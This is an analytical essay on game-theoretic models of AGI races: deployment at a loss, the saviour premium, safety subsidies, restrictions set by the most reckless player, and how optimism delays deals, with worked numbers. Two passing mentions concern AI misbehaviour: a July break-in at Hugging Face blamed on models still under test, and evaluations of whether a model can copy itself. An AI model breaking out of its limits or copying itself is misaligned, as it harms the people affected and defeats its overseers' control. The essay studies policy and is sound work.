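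With the original numbers, leading beats following whenever V is above I/(1 − p), or about 5.6. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only when V is above (I + pD)/(1 − p), or about 117. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Doubling D leaves the lower limit unchanged and raises the upper one to about 228, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which countries deploy at a loss. Tan's Proposition 3 states this with a sign error, giving the gap that grows with D as the lower limit minus the upper (V_P − V_S) instead of V_S − V_P.

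Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides against a first strike can expect to survive, so the damage from a nuclear war counts against striking but not against waiting.

The probability of catastrophe doesn't cancel completely, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize, but it matters surprisingly little. By the same formula, a confident country that puts p at 1% prefers leading to following by 94, and a worried one that puts p at 50% prefers it by 45. The confident country expects to gain 84 by deploying, while the worried one expects to lose 455 by deploying and 500 by following. Both deploy, so an outsider couldn't tell from their behaviour that they disagreed. With these numbers, a country would prefer to follow only if it put p above 95%.

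### When each side trusts itself more

Each country may also believe that it would deploy AGI more safely than its rival. Suppose each puts the probability of catastrophe at 10% if it deploys first and at 20% if the other does. Leading is still worth −15, but following is now worth −200. The advantage of leading has grown from 85 to 185. The extra 100 is

D(p_rival − p_self),

which Tan writes as D(π_self − π_rival), where π = 1 − p is the probability of a safe outcome. Tan calls it the saviour premium. Each country deploys to prevent the other from doing it worse, although both would have had 0 if neither had deployed.

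A larger D strengthens this motive, and doubling D doubles the premium. Tan concludes that a limited disaster could speed up the race between parties that each trust their own precautions, unless it led them to change what the winner stands to gain or lose. Many people hope such a disaster would instead frighten governments into cooperating.

Tan finds this reasoning among the heads of AI companies. Dario Amodei has argued that Anthropic must be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk has presented his company xAI as a corrective to competitors he considered misaligned. Sam Altman has described American-led AGI as the only hedge against authoritarian alternatives.

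Two countries can't each be safer than the other, so at least one is wrong. Tan doesn't work out what would happen if they agreed on which was safer, but the same formulas apply. Suppose both accept that the probability of catastrophe is 10% if the first country deploys and 20% if the second does. The first still prefers to lead. For the second, leading is worth 80 − 200 − 5 = −125 and following is worth −100, so it prefers to follow. A larger D strengthens this preference, so fear of catastrophe restrains the less safe country once it accepts that it is less safe.

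This makes comparisons between developers especially valuable to a negotiator. Two labs could argue for years about whether AI is dangerous, and the answer might not change what either does. But if a trusted evaluator found that one lab's safeguards work much better than the other's, the lab with the weaker safeguards might agree to wait. It might still refuse if it thought the rival's victory would be a disaster in itself. Tan leaves out this possibility by setting the follower's payoff to zero.

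Tan equates the saviour premium with the unilateralist's curse, but a developer under the curse would build even if nobody else wanted to. A country moved by the saviour premium may know that deploying will do harm, but it deploys because it expects its rival to do worse. A credible promise from the rival to hold back would remove the saviour premium but would not affect the curse.

Tan's results also depend on the winner taking nearly everything. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that assumption, arguing that solving technical alignment would leave other dangers, such as misuse, so the first country to build a well-behaved system would not necessarily have won. In the example with equal safety, the advantage of leading would fall from 85 to 49 if the follower kept 20% of the value. Tan therefore proposes sharing the prize and making whoever deploys an unsafe system pay for it.

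### Disagreement about how cheap safety is

Tan's countries can make AGI safer only by waiting. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers decide how much to spend on safety. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between making its system perform better and making it safer. If x is the computing power it spends on performance and y the amount it spends on safety, then

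performance = B·xᵝ

safety = A·yᵅ / performanceᶿ.

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how fast the returns grow. A positive θ means more capable systems are harder to make safe. Safety is the odds against a disaster, so a safety of 9 means 9 to 1, or a 90% chance of avoiding one. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the developers' total performance, and a disaster harms all of them.

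Developers can disagree about A, which determines how much safety a given amount of spending produces. Suppose A is really 10, B is 1, α and β are both ½, and θ is 1. A cautious developer that spends 4 units on performance gets a performance of 2. If it also spends 4 units on safety, its odds of avoiding a disaster are 10 to 1, or about 91%. A confident developer that believes A is 40 thinks it can get the same odds by spending only a quarter of a unit on safety. If it does, its real odds are 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. The confident developer may want the same level of safety as the cautious one but get less because it overestimates A.

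Each developer in the model knows what the others believe but keeps its own view, which is possible because their priors differ. Jensen and colleagues ask which developer a government or cloud provider should offer cheaper computing power to if it wants to prevent a disaster.

They find that helping the more cautious developer is safer if the developers' beliefs about A are far enough apart. But if one is only slightly more cautious, helping the more confident one can be safer.

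The reason is that a subsidy also changes what the other developer does. If the cautious developer gets cheaper computing power, the confident one may cut its safety spending to keep up, and the cautious one may not spend enough extra on safety to compensate. If the confident developer gets the subsidy instead, its lead lets it spend more on safety, and its cautious rival is less willing to cut corners in response. Jensen and colleagues give this explanation for developers that disagree about how bad a disaster would be, and it probably applies to small disagreements about A as well. But a developer that thinks safety is almost free will spend very little on it even with a lead, so subsidizing that developer mostly makes it more likely to win.

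These findings come from numerical calculations because Jensen and colleagues couldn't prove most of their claims algebraically. They solved the model for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. The rule about developers with very different beliefs holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster, and fails if every developer can cause one independently. The July break-in at Hugging Face is some evidence for the second case, because the models responsible were still being tested and no developer had won the race.

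The best policy also depends on what counts as caution. If caution means expecting a disaster to be worse, it is often better to help the cautious developer's rival, even when the difference between the two isn't small. In the example that Jensen and colleagues plot, the cautious developer is right about A, so a government that doesn't know which developer is right can't simply copy the policy.

Two other results depend less on knowing who is right. A large enough subsidy to any one developer can make a disaster very unlikely, because that developer gets so far ahead that it can concentrate on safety. This holds if a disaster would leave the developers worse off and if the reward for winning is fixed, so that a developer far ahead gains nothing by making its system more capable. For identical developers, making computing power more expensive for everyone improves safety only if θ is greater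 than α/β, which is 1 in the example above. Below that, higher prices reduce spending on safety by enough to make a disaster more likely.

### Different trade-offs, equal restrictions

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. Hans Bethe was convinced that it wouldn't, while others were less sure. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought it better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of ending humanity. He later agreed to proceed if the chance was below about three in a million.

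Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models players who choose how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions any player chooses. If there is no catastrophe, players with looser restrictions are more likely to win.

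If one lab restricts its system more tightly than its rival, the rival's system is already creating the risk. The stricter lab can loosen its restrictions to match and improve its chance of winning without adding any danger. So whenever the players settle on fixed choices, they all have the same restrictions, even if they weigh winning against avoiding catastrophe very differently. How loose those restrictions are depends only on the player that values winning most relative to avoiding catastrophe, because it is the most tempted to loosen them further.

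In one of Polborn's examples, the risk rises evenly as restrictions loosen, and the keenest player values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. Polborn's formula then gives these chances of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome:

| Odds that a system with 10% looser restrictions beats a single rival | 2 players | 5 players | 10 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 to 1 | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
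| 17 to 1 | 42% | 32% | 21% |

The players in the lower row take far greater risks than those in the upper row because a small advantage nearly decides their race, not because they care more about winning. Having no restrictions is also always stable, because a player that restricts itself while the others don't loses its chance of winning and makes nobody safer.

The players in Polborn's model agree about the risk but value winning differently. Polborn doesn't consider different estimates of the risk, but a low estimate should work much like a strong desire to win. When the risk and the value of winning are both small, halving a player's estimate has about the same effect as doubling its gain from winning. The lab with the lowest estimate would then set the restrictions for every lab. If several labs publish similar safety rules, this may mean only that none can be stricter than that lab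 without falling behind.

In this model, two players are usually the worst case, because with more rivals a slightly looser system is less likely to be enough to win. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite result. In that paper, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting a fixed pool among more firms shifts more of it towards speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous when it does. Polborn's earlier model has no pool to divide, because players can loosen restrictions without using any resources. A government considering whether to merge its labs would first need to know whether they gain speed mainly by dropping precautions or by spending more.

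Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explains why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hurt the firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This is close to Tan's argument. But in this model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

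Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make AGI more or less dangerous, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources are more likely to make AGI safer when there are few firms, since these can then invest in both speed and safety.

### When fear makes restraint stable

In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) reach a more hopeful result than Tan's. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to reach AGI gets a larger prize than the second. If either accelerates, both bear an expected loss c from the added danger.

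Suppose the prizes are 100 and 20. Countries that move at the same pace each have a 50% chance of being first. A country at the baseline pace has only a 30% chance against one that accelerates. One country's expected payoffs are then:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| Accelerate | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If the rival accelerates, accelerating gains the country 16 whatever c is, because it bears that cost either way and the cost cancels, as in Tan. If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating still gains 16 but adds the cost c. In general, the gain is the increase in the country's chance of being first (here 20 percentage points) times the difference between the prizes.

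With c at 10, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both end up with 50 instead of the 60 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 25, neither gains by accelerating alone, so mutual restraint is stable once they reach it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, so they could get stuck there. Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends on how dangerous the players think it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on LessWrong, lets readers enter their own probability of doom for this reason.

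Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risk alike and leave differing perceptions for later work, but their table can be used to estimate the effect. Suppose D is 250. The worried country thinks acceleration adds 10 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe, so it sets c at 25. The confident country thinks it adds 4, so it sets c at 10. The confident country accelerates whatever its rival does, and the worried country, knowing this, accelerates too. By their own estimates, the worried country gets 35 and the confident one gets 50, although each would have got 60 if both had held back. Both would therefore prefer a deal to hold back, but the confident country would break it unless it faced a penalty for doing so.

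Two worried countries can also end up racing if they don't trust each other. Let r be the probability a country gives to its rival accelerating. Holding back avoids c only if the rival holds back too, so restraint is worthwhile when

(1 − r)c > 16.

With c at 25, a country can hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will accelerate is below 36%. With c at 160, it can hold back even if it puts that chance at nearly 90%. Countries that fear catastrophe more can therefore cooperate with less trust, though they still need some.

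Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds. AGI might arrive in any round, and AI earns money in the meantime. Suppose c is 10, so that accelerating alone is worth an extra 6 if AGI arrives in the current round. If AGI doesn't arrive, accelerating costs 2 because the rushed programme earns less. Restraint is then stable if the chance of AGI in each round is below 25%. A country that puts this chance at 10% would hold back, but one that puts it at 40% would accelerate. Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can therefore start a race between countries that agree completely about its dangers.

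In a long race, each country can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does. The threat works only if each can detect when the other accelerates, and it weakens as AGI gets closer, because there may be little time left for punishment.

### Four kinds of race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when two states would each benefit from pausing work on superintelligence. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. One state, the frontrunner, is more capable than the other.

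A state's choice depends mainly on D/V, the harm from a catastrophe divided by the value of a safe win. A state pauses when D/V exceeds the thresholds below, which come from formulas in the paper's appendix. The last two rows describe a race in which the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning if both states act alike.

| State | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
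| Equal rivals, winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Equal rivals, more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, loser keeps 30% of the prize | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Frontrunner, winner takes all | always | 1.4 |
| Laggard, winner takes all | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four worlds. When the rivals are equal and D/V is 1, both states race, which the paper calls Preemption. At 5, each state pauses only if it expects the other to pause, which it calls Trust. At 10, both pause whatever they expect, which it calls Safe Harmony. The fourth world, Subversion, can arise when one state is clearly ahead. In the last two rows, where D/V is 3, the frontrunner pauses because it has a good chance of winning safely, while the laggard races because it has little chance of winning unless it does.

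The paper treats D/V as a fact that both states share, and leaves differing beliefs to future work. If two equally capable rivals disagreed, a confident state that put D/V at 1 would race whatever the other did. A worried state that put it at 5 would race in response. One that put it at 10 would pause, and its more confident rival would win about 82% of the time. Subversion can thus come from a difference in beliefs as well as a difference in capability.

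Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as damaging, which would make a joint pause more likely. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded in 2023 and 2024. Two of the researchers work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely. Public opinion may also be a poor guide to how damaging a government thinks losing control would be, as President Trump's rejection of global AI rules suggests.

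### What the rival does if a country waits

D/V is also 10 in the example used for Tan's model, where both countries deploy. Roussel and colleagues reach the opposite result partly because a state that pauses can still win. It has about an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races, and its victory would be completely safe, so pausing lowers the overall chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 12% even though the rival doesn't slow down. A paused state could plausibly win if "pausing" means continuing with every possible precaution, but not if it means stopping work. If a paused state could never beat a racing one, D would cancel here too, and a state would race whenever its rival did.

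In these models, therefore, fear can't restrain a country if holding back wouldn't make anyone safer. They differ mainly in their assumptions about what the rival will do if the country waits. Tan assumes the rival will deploy, because the race is already under way. Abraham and colleagues study countries that haven't yet chosen, so each may still be willing to hold back if the other does. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm's commitment to slow down directly changes its competitors' choices.

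A small change to Tan's example shows how much depends on this assumption. Suppose that if a country waits, its rival deploys with probability r, and that otherwise neither country ever deploys. With p at 10% for both, waiting is worth −100r and deploying is worth −15, so waiting is better if r is below 15%. That limit rises to 57.5% if D is 2,000 and to 91.5% if D is 10,000. So a larger catastrophe does deter countries, unless each is almost certain that the other will deploy.

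This deterrence is weaker when each country trusts its own AGI more than its rival's. If each expects a 10% chance of catastrophe from its own AGI and 20% from its rival's, it should wait only if r is below 7.5%. A larger D raises that limit, but never above 50%, so a country that thinks its rival is more likely than not to try to deploy first will try to do so itself, however terrible the catastrophe would be. Two parties that each consider themselves the safer one therefore need far more reassurance about each other's plans than two that consider themselves equally safe.

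Companies may also wait so that they can learn from a rival. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them delay so that a rival tries the technology first. The danger of early deployment is greater when the firms' technologies are more alike. Waiting to learn from a rival's failure is useful only if everyone survives it, so this motive should be stronger for ordinary accidents than for the catastrophes in Tan's model.

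A government can lower r among its own labs by forbidding all of them to deploy. Between governments, r depends on trust and on what each can verify.

### Observing how a rival responds

The most direct evidence is how rivals respond when one competitor visibly slows down. If OpenAI's rivals kept the same pace during the slowdowns that Altman has described, that would fit Tan's assumption. If they slowed as well, one competitor's restraint may encourage restraint in others. A short pause is a weak test, though, because competitors may not hear about it in time to respond, and they may slow down for unrelated reasons, such as a shortage of chips. A better test would be a modest slowdown that a lab or government announces in advance, with a fixed end date and outside monitoring. The side that slowed down would lose little if its rival didn't respond.

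A developer's behavior when it has a secure lead can also help show why it is racing. In Tan's model, a leader that can verify that its rival won't be able to deploy for a long time has no reason to rush, so it should go back to weighing the benefits against the risks. If it keeps racing with no competitor close behind, it probably isn't racing out of fear. It may think the risk is low or the prize enormous, in which case reassurance about its rival won't slow it down.

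Monitoring could make a race more dangerous near its end. Tan warns that a country that learns its rival is about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. So a country that behaves calmly under inspection while AGI is years away may not do so when it is close.

Reactions to accidents should differ too. If an accident convinces everyone that a catastrophe would be worse than they thought, Abraham and colleagues' model implies that restraint becomes easier, while Tan expects the pace to stay the same or increase. Public statements can't show which prediction is right. Both Amodei and Altman have called for shared limits since the July break-in, but a lab trapped in Tan's race would also want rules that bound its rivals. Bueno de Mesquita similarly notes in the UChicago Harris article that firms may support regulation because it relieves them of the pressure to keep up. Changes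 in spending, training schedules and release dates would be better evidence.

How much the second-placed developer earns and how quickly it catches up can show whether the winner takes everything. If followers keep attracting customers and closing the gap, being first is a smaller advantage than Tan assumes. This evidence may not carry over to AGI, because the first system able to improve itself could turn a brief lead into a permanent one.

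A negotiator can test for the saviour premium by asking each party to estimate the chance of catastrophe if it deploys first and if each of its rivals does. If every party rates itself safest, tests that compare their safeguards may help more than further argument about the overall danger. However, labs have an obvious reason to overstate their own safety when they give these estimates.

She can also ask each party how likely its rival is to go ahead if it holds back, and compare the answer with the highest r at which waiting is still worthwhile. In Tan's example with D at 2,000 and equal safety, that limit is 57.5%. A country that puts r at 90% won't change course if new evidence raises D to 3,000, because the limit rises only to about 72%. Evidence that lowered its estimate of r to 50% would make it wait.

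## Finding out whether a deal exists and why it may be delayed

Two countries that race only because each expects the other to race might both prefer an agreement to hold back. They can reach one only if each believes it would be better off with the agreement than without it. Economists call the set of such agreements the contract zone. The countries' beliefs may leave the zone empty, or may delay a deal inside it for months or years.

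### From a lawsuit to an AI race

Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, gives a simple test for a lawsuit. If the plaintiff wins in court, the defendant must pay her J. She thinks she will win with probability p₁, and he thinks she will win with probability p₂. Going to court costs her c₁ and him c₂. She will settle for no less than p₁J − c₁, and he will pay no more than p₂J + c₂. No settlement exists if and only if her minimum is above his maximum, which means that

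p₁ − p₂ > (c₁ + c₂)/J.

Suppose J is $1 million and each side would spend $100,000 on lawyers, so the right-hand side is 0.2. If she puts her chance of winning at 70% and he puts it at 40%, she wants at least $600,000 and he will pay at most $500,000. They go to court, although both know this will cost a combined $200,000. If he raised his estimate to 55%, he would pay up to $650,000 and they could settle.

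Settlement is also easier when a judge sets damages in proportion to the strength of the case than when the judge awards everything or nothing. With proportional damages, a small disagreement about the case doesn't become a large disagreement about the award. A winner-takes-all race resembles the all-or-nothing court.

Yildiz wasn't writing about AI, but the same comparison works for two states that could either race or make a deal. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and they can divide it. Each gives itself a 60% chance of winning a race. A catastrophe would destroy the prize and cost each state 100, and a deal removes the danger. For a state that puts the probability of catastrophe at 5%, racing is worth

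0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 100 = 52,

so it will demand at least 52 in a deal. A state that puts the probability at 20% will accept 48 − 20 = 28.

| The two estimates of catastrophe | Minimum demands | Left to share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 52 and 52 | −4, so no deal |
| 5% and 20% | 52 and 28 | 20 |
| 20% and 20% | 28 and 28 | 44 |

The two states in the middle row can make a deal even though they disagree about the danger, while those in the top row can't, despite agreeing about it. With these numbers, a deal exists whenever the two states' estimates of the danger add up to at least 12.5%, however far apart they are. A state that puts the danger at zero could make a deal with one that puts it at 15%.

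The worried state gets the smaller share of any deal, though. The confident state won't accept less than 52, so the worried state gets at most 48. If they split the extra 20 evenly, the confident state gets 62 and the worried state gets 38.

Optimism about winning, by contrast, closes the zone. If each state gave itself a 75% chance of winning, the states in the middle row would demand about 66 and 40, and the deal would disappear. The two states in the top row each put their chance of winning at 60%. These estimates add up to 120%, so at least one state is wrong about what it would be giving up. If each lowered its estimate to 55%, they would demand about 47 each and could settle without becoming any more worried. A negotiator may therefore make more progress by showing both sides how close the race is than by arguing about the danger.

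In Tan's model of the race, the harm from a catastrophe cancelled out because a country that held back still suffered from its rival's AGI. It doesn't cancel out here because a deal holds back both countries. But if the states thought the deal would remove only half of the danger, the worried one would need about 42 and the confident one about 56, so the amount left to share would shrink from 20 to about 2. Even a badly frightened state may not find a deal worth signing if neither side expects it to work very well.

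### Why each side gains by seeming unworried

Suppose both states really put the probability of catastrophe at 20%, and each values a race at 28. If each knew the other's estimate, they might split a prize worth 100 evenly. If one state convinced the other that its own estimate was only 5%, it would appear to value a race at 52. If each then received its apparent value for a race and they split the remaining 20 evenly, the bluffing state would get 62. But if both bluffed, each would demand at least 52. Their demands would total more than 100, so the talks would fail and they would end up in a race.

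Yildiz found the same incentive in models of longer negotiations. A negotiator with optimistic, firmly held beliefs gets a larger share, so if the parties couldn't see each other's beliefs, they would try to build a reputation for holding such beliefs. This would probably cause further delay.

President Trump's dismissals of the danger are therefore weak evidence of what he believes. A government that publishes frank warnings about losing control of AI weakens its bargaining position in talks about who gives up what. But it may also be easier to trust, because in the model by Abraham and colleagues a worried country may keep a promise to hold back even without the threat of a penalty. A state that plays down the danger can thus win better terms while making the other side less confident that it will honour them.

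### Why optimists may settle at once

A verdict ends a lawsuit, but governments that fail to agree this month can usually talk again next month, so what they turn down today depends on what they expect from later talks. In *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yildiz studied two people dividing a dollar that loses value until they agree. Each day one of them makes an offer, and the other accepts or refuses. Being the one to make the offer represents whatever gives a side more bargaining power at that moment.

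Suppose the dollar will be worth 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that, and each person is sure they will be the one to make tomorrow's offer. The other person would get nothing by refusing that offer, so each expects to get the whole 70 cents by waiting. Satisfying both today would take $1.40, and they have only $1 to divide, so they wait and lose 30 cents.

Now they have four days, the dollar loses 30% of its value each day, and each is sure of making every remaining offer. On day 3 they would wait for day 4, as before. Both know this on day 2, so refusing an offer then means waiting two days while the dollar loses about half its value. Whoever makes the offer on day 2 therefore gives the other 49% of what is left and keeps 51%. On day 1, each expects to be the one who keeps that 51% of the remaining 70 cents, or about 36 cents. Together they expect about 71 cents, which is less than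 the full dollar available on day 1, so they settle immediately.

They are as optimistic as before, but they foresee a standoff on day 3, so having the upper hand on day 2 is worth little. Yildiz proved more generally that two parties agree at once if both know that they will remain optimistic for long enough and neither changes its beliefs much along the way. Excessive optimism alone therefore doesn't explain long delays.

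This theorem is mainly about optimism over future bargaining power. A government that expects to win the race is optimistic about something it can get without an agreement, and Yildiz warns that parties may hold out for such an alternative however long the other side's optimism lasts. A negotiator therefore needs to apply the lawsuit test first, because the theorem gives some hope only if the contract zone isn't empty.

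The economist Nageeb Ali, whose work Yildiz's survey describes, found that with three or more parties even lasting optimism can delay a deal, though the loss from delay disappears as the parties make offers more frequently. Talks among several labs or governments might therefore go better if the parties can exchange proposals every week rather than only at an annual summit.

### Waiting for the deadline

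A deadline brings the delay back. Neither side can threaten to keep negotiating after it, so whichever side has the stronger bargaining position on the last day can take almost everything. The more optimistic a side is about having that position, the more it expects to gain by waiting.

Suppose waiting until the deadline destroys 20% of the value, and each side gives itself a 65% chance of having the upper hand at the end. Each then expects 0.65 × 80 = 52 out of the original 100, so no settlement today can satisfy both. In general, they wait if their two chances add up to more than 1 by at least the share of the value lost divided by the share that remains. Here that threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and their chances exceed 1 by 0.30. If each is certain of having the upper hand, they will wait even if waiting destroys nearly half of the value.

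Both sides know from the start that they will settle only at the last minute. Both would also prefer, by their own beliefs, to let whoever has the stronger bargaining position next week take everything. If a week's delay reduces the value by 2%, each would expect about 64 from this arrangement instead of 52. In the model they can't sign such a contract, because an offer can only divide the value available at the time. Real negotiators could try it with contingent terms.

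Alp Simsek and Yildiz found that deadlines cause less delay when the parties are unsure when the deadline will arrive, and more when bargaining power tends to stay with whichever side has it. Nobody knows when the first AGI will arrive, so by this reasoning it should cause less delay than a summit with a fixed date, at least until it is visibly close. But waiting carries an extra risk in talks about AI, since labs may build dangerous systems in the meantime. The worried side will think this risk is larger than the confident side does, so it may concede first.

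### Waiting for events to persuade the other side

A party that is confident in its position expects coming events to prove it right. If it thinks those events will also persuade the other side, it has a reason to wait. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004) showed that this can delay an agreement even when optimism alone wouldn't.

Suppose two governments negotiate in rounds, and each round of delay reduces the deal's value by 0.1%. Each thinks it will have the upper hand in 80% of rounds, and holds this opinion about as firmly as if it had watched ten earlier rounds. As they see who has the upper hand, both revise their estimates, quickly at first and then more slowly. Yildiz's formulas imply they will settle between about round 44 and round 67.

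By the time the two sides settle, their estimates of their own chances of having the upper hand add up to about 110%, down from 160%. In other circumstances, a disagreement this large would be enough to cause delay until about round 6,000. They settle because the other side now learns too slowly for another round of persuasion to be worthwhile.

If each party had held its opinion as firmly as if it had watched a thousand rounds, they would have settled at once, because neither could have hoped to persuade the other. So stubborn parties can reach a deal sooner than open-minded ones.

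In this model, too, both sides know the settlement date in advance, but they can't settle sooner because they disagree about what the terms will be on that date. The possible loss from this kind of delay is about 17% of the value, according to Yildiz's survey.

The worried and confident parties who gave conditional forecasts would both have reason to delay a deal until an evaluator had tested whether a model could copy itself, because each expected the result to move the other toward its own view. A negotiator could shorten the delay by paying for an earlier evaluation. If the parties' own forecasts show that neither would change its view much, she could also point this out.

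The best evidence for this explanation comes from medical malpractice cases. Yildiz's survey reports that the economist Yasutora Watanabe fitted a model of this kind to all such cases in Florida between 1985 and 1999. His estimates imply that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning in court at 96% on average, while defendants put it at 30%. The actual figure was about 50%. Settlement took 1.7 years on average, and the model reproduced the pattern of delays well.

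But Watanabe inferred those beliefs from how the cases went, and the model's good fit doesn't rule out other reasons for delay. Parties settle before arbitration more often when the arbitrator must choose one side's final offer than when the arbitrator can choose any figure, and Henry Farber and Max Bazerman argued that excessive optimism can't explain this pattern.

### Whether mutual optimism can start a war

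The idea of an empty contract zone resembles the historian Geoffrey Blainey's explanation of war. He argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative power, so that each expects more from fighting than the other will concede. *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) models two nations that have different priors about who would eventually win and can bargain while they fight, with the advantage shifting between them at random. In the model, the longer a war lasts, the less likely later disputes are to lead to fighting. If another war does break out, it is likely to be shorter the longer and costlier the last one was. Presumably both sides learn more about who is stronger from a long war.

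Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that rational leaders wouldn't need to learn by fighting. They illustrate this with a game in which Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins, and each pays a small fee.

Alice rolls a 4 and is inclined to play, because she is more likely to win than lose against a random number. But Bob reasons the same way and will play only with a 4 or more, so she can at best tie and needs at least a 5. Bob works this out too, so a 5 also loses and only a 6 is left. Two sixes tie, and the fee turns the tie into a loss, so they never play, whatever they roll.

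Fey and Ramsay proved that the same reasoning rules out war through mutual optimism if the two sides share a common prior, both know when war is about to begin, war costs more than a settlement, and either side can get the settlement by choosing it. A leader who sees that the enemy is willing to fight should then ask what the enemy knows and lower her estimate of her own chance of winning. The result holds despite some errors, such as ignoring bad news, but not all.

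The reasoning can fail without a common prior. Suppose Alice thinks a coin lands heads 60% of the time, Bob thinks it lands tails 60% of the time, and neither has any private information about it. If the stake is 1 and the fee is less than 0.2, both want to bet. Alice learns nothing from Bob's willingness to bet, because she already knew what he thought of the coin.

In *The Common Priors Assumption*, Fey and Ramsay (2005) accept that differing priors can lead to war, but they don't think this explains much. They compare this explanation to saying that nations fight because they like to. Like Hanson and Cowen, they would treat differences in education, culture or experience as differences in information.

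They also give an example in which two countries with a common prior come to disagree after learning the same fact. There are six equally likely states of the world, and country A would win a war in states 1 and 2. A knows that the true state is 2, 5 or 6, while B knows that it is 2, 3 or 5, so both put A's chance of winning at 1/3. If both learn that the state isn't 3, A's estimate stays at 1/3 and B's rises to 1/2. Two parties whose estimates diverge after an AI incident may therefore still have a common prior, and they might agree again if they shared more of what they know.

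Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”*, replied that differing priors are useful for studying how rational opponents who disagree might settle their disagreement during a war. Yildiz's survey adds that such disagreements can be expected because bargaining power often depends on a single event, such as one judge's ruling in one case, and past data leave plenty of room for different opinions about it. The arrival of AGI would be such an event.

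Smith and Stam's assumption seems closer to how people reason about AI. In the 2023 collaboration, the sceptics and the concerned participants hardly changed their estimates. If they had reasoned like Alice and Bob with the dice, each group would have taken the other's confidence as strong evidence.

### The power to impose peace

Slantchev and Tarar make the sharpest criticism of the theorem in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*. They point out that in Fey and Ramsay's model, either side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight. Suppose war is worth 25 to each of two countries, and the settlement gives them 80 and 20. The second country would do better by fighting, but the first prevents war by choosing to negotiate, so the peace has nothing to do with what either side believes about its strength.

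In the more usual model, a defender that is content with the present arrangement has to offer its challenger enough to prevent a war. Suppose they dispute a prize of 100 and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 10. A strong challenger would win with a probability of 75% and a weak one with a probability of 25%, so war is worth 65 to a strong challenger and 15 to a weak one. The defender doesn't know which it faces and can make one offer.

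Offering the challenger 65 guarantees peace and leaves the defender with 35. Offering 15 leaves the defender with 85 if the challenger is weak, but leads to a war worth 15 to the defender if the challenger is strong. If the defender thinks the chance of a strong challenger is below about 71%, it does better on average by making the low offer. War then breaks out if the challenger is strong, even though both sides can be rational and have the same prior.

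Fey and Ramsay object that this war happens only because the talks stop too early. Once the challenger refuses 15, the defender knows it faces a strong challenger and would rather give up 65 than fight. If the two had a hotline, the defender would call with a better offer.

Slantchev and Tarar reply that with three or more possible levels of strength, even after a refusal the defender may still be optimistic enough to gamble on a middling offer. Besides, a defender that could always stop the war by calling again would never have to concede anything, because it could reject every demand, decline to fight, and keep what it has.

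The settlement in Fey and Ramsay's model also has to be the same whichever side asks for it. *Online Appendix for “Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War”* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2010) shows that even a tiny reward for making the other side give way first makes war possible again. If the reward is 1 and a war would leave a country 24 worse off than the settlement, the country will stand firm if it thinks the chance that its opponent will fight is below 4%, but sometimes the opponent does fight.

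### Which assumptions fit an AI race

None of these political scientists was writing about AI. Their assumption that one side can stop the conflict alone is the one that fits a race between states worst, because ending a race takes both states. If Washington stopped its labs, Beijing's could carry on, and Washington would lose the race without getting a settlement.

The assumption could hold between labs in one country. If either of two labs could get a regulator to halt both, a lab that lost confidence could end the race by itself. A lab whose rival never used this power would also have to consider what the rival knew. In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for shared rules, but the American president publicly rejected the idea, so they had no regulator to ask for a halt.

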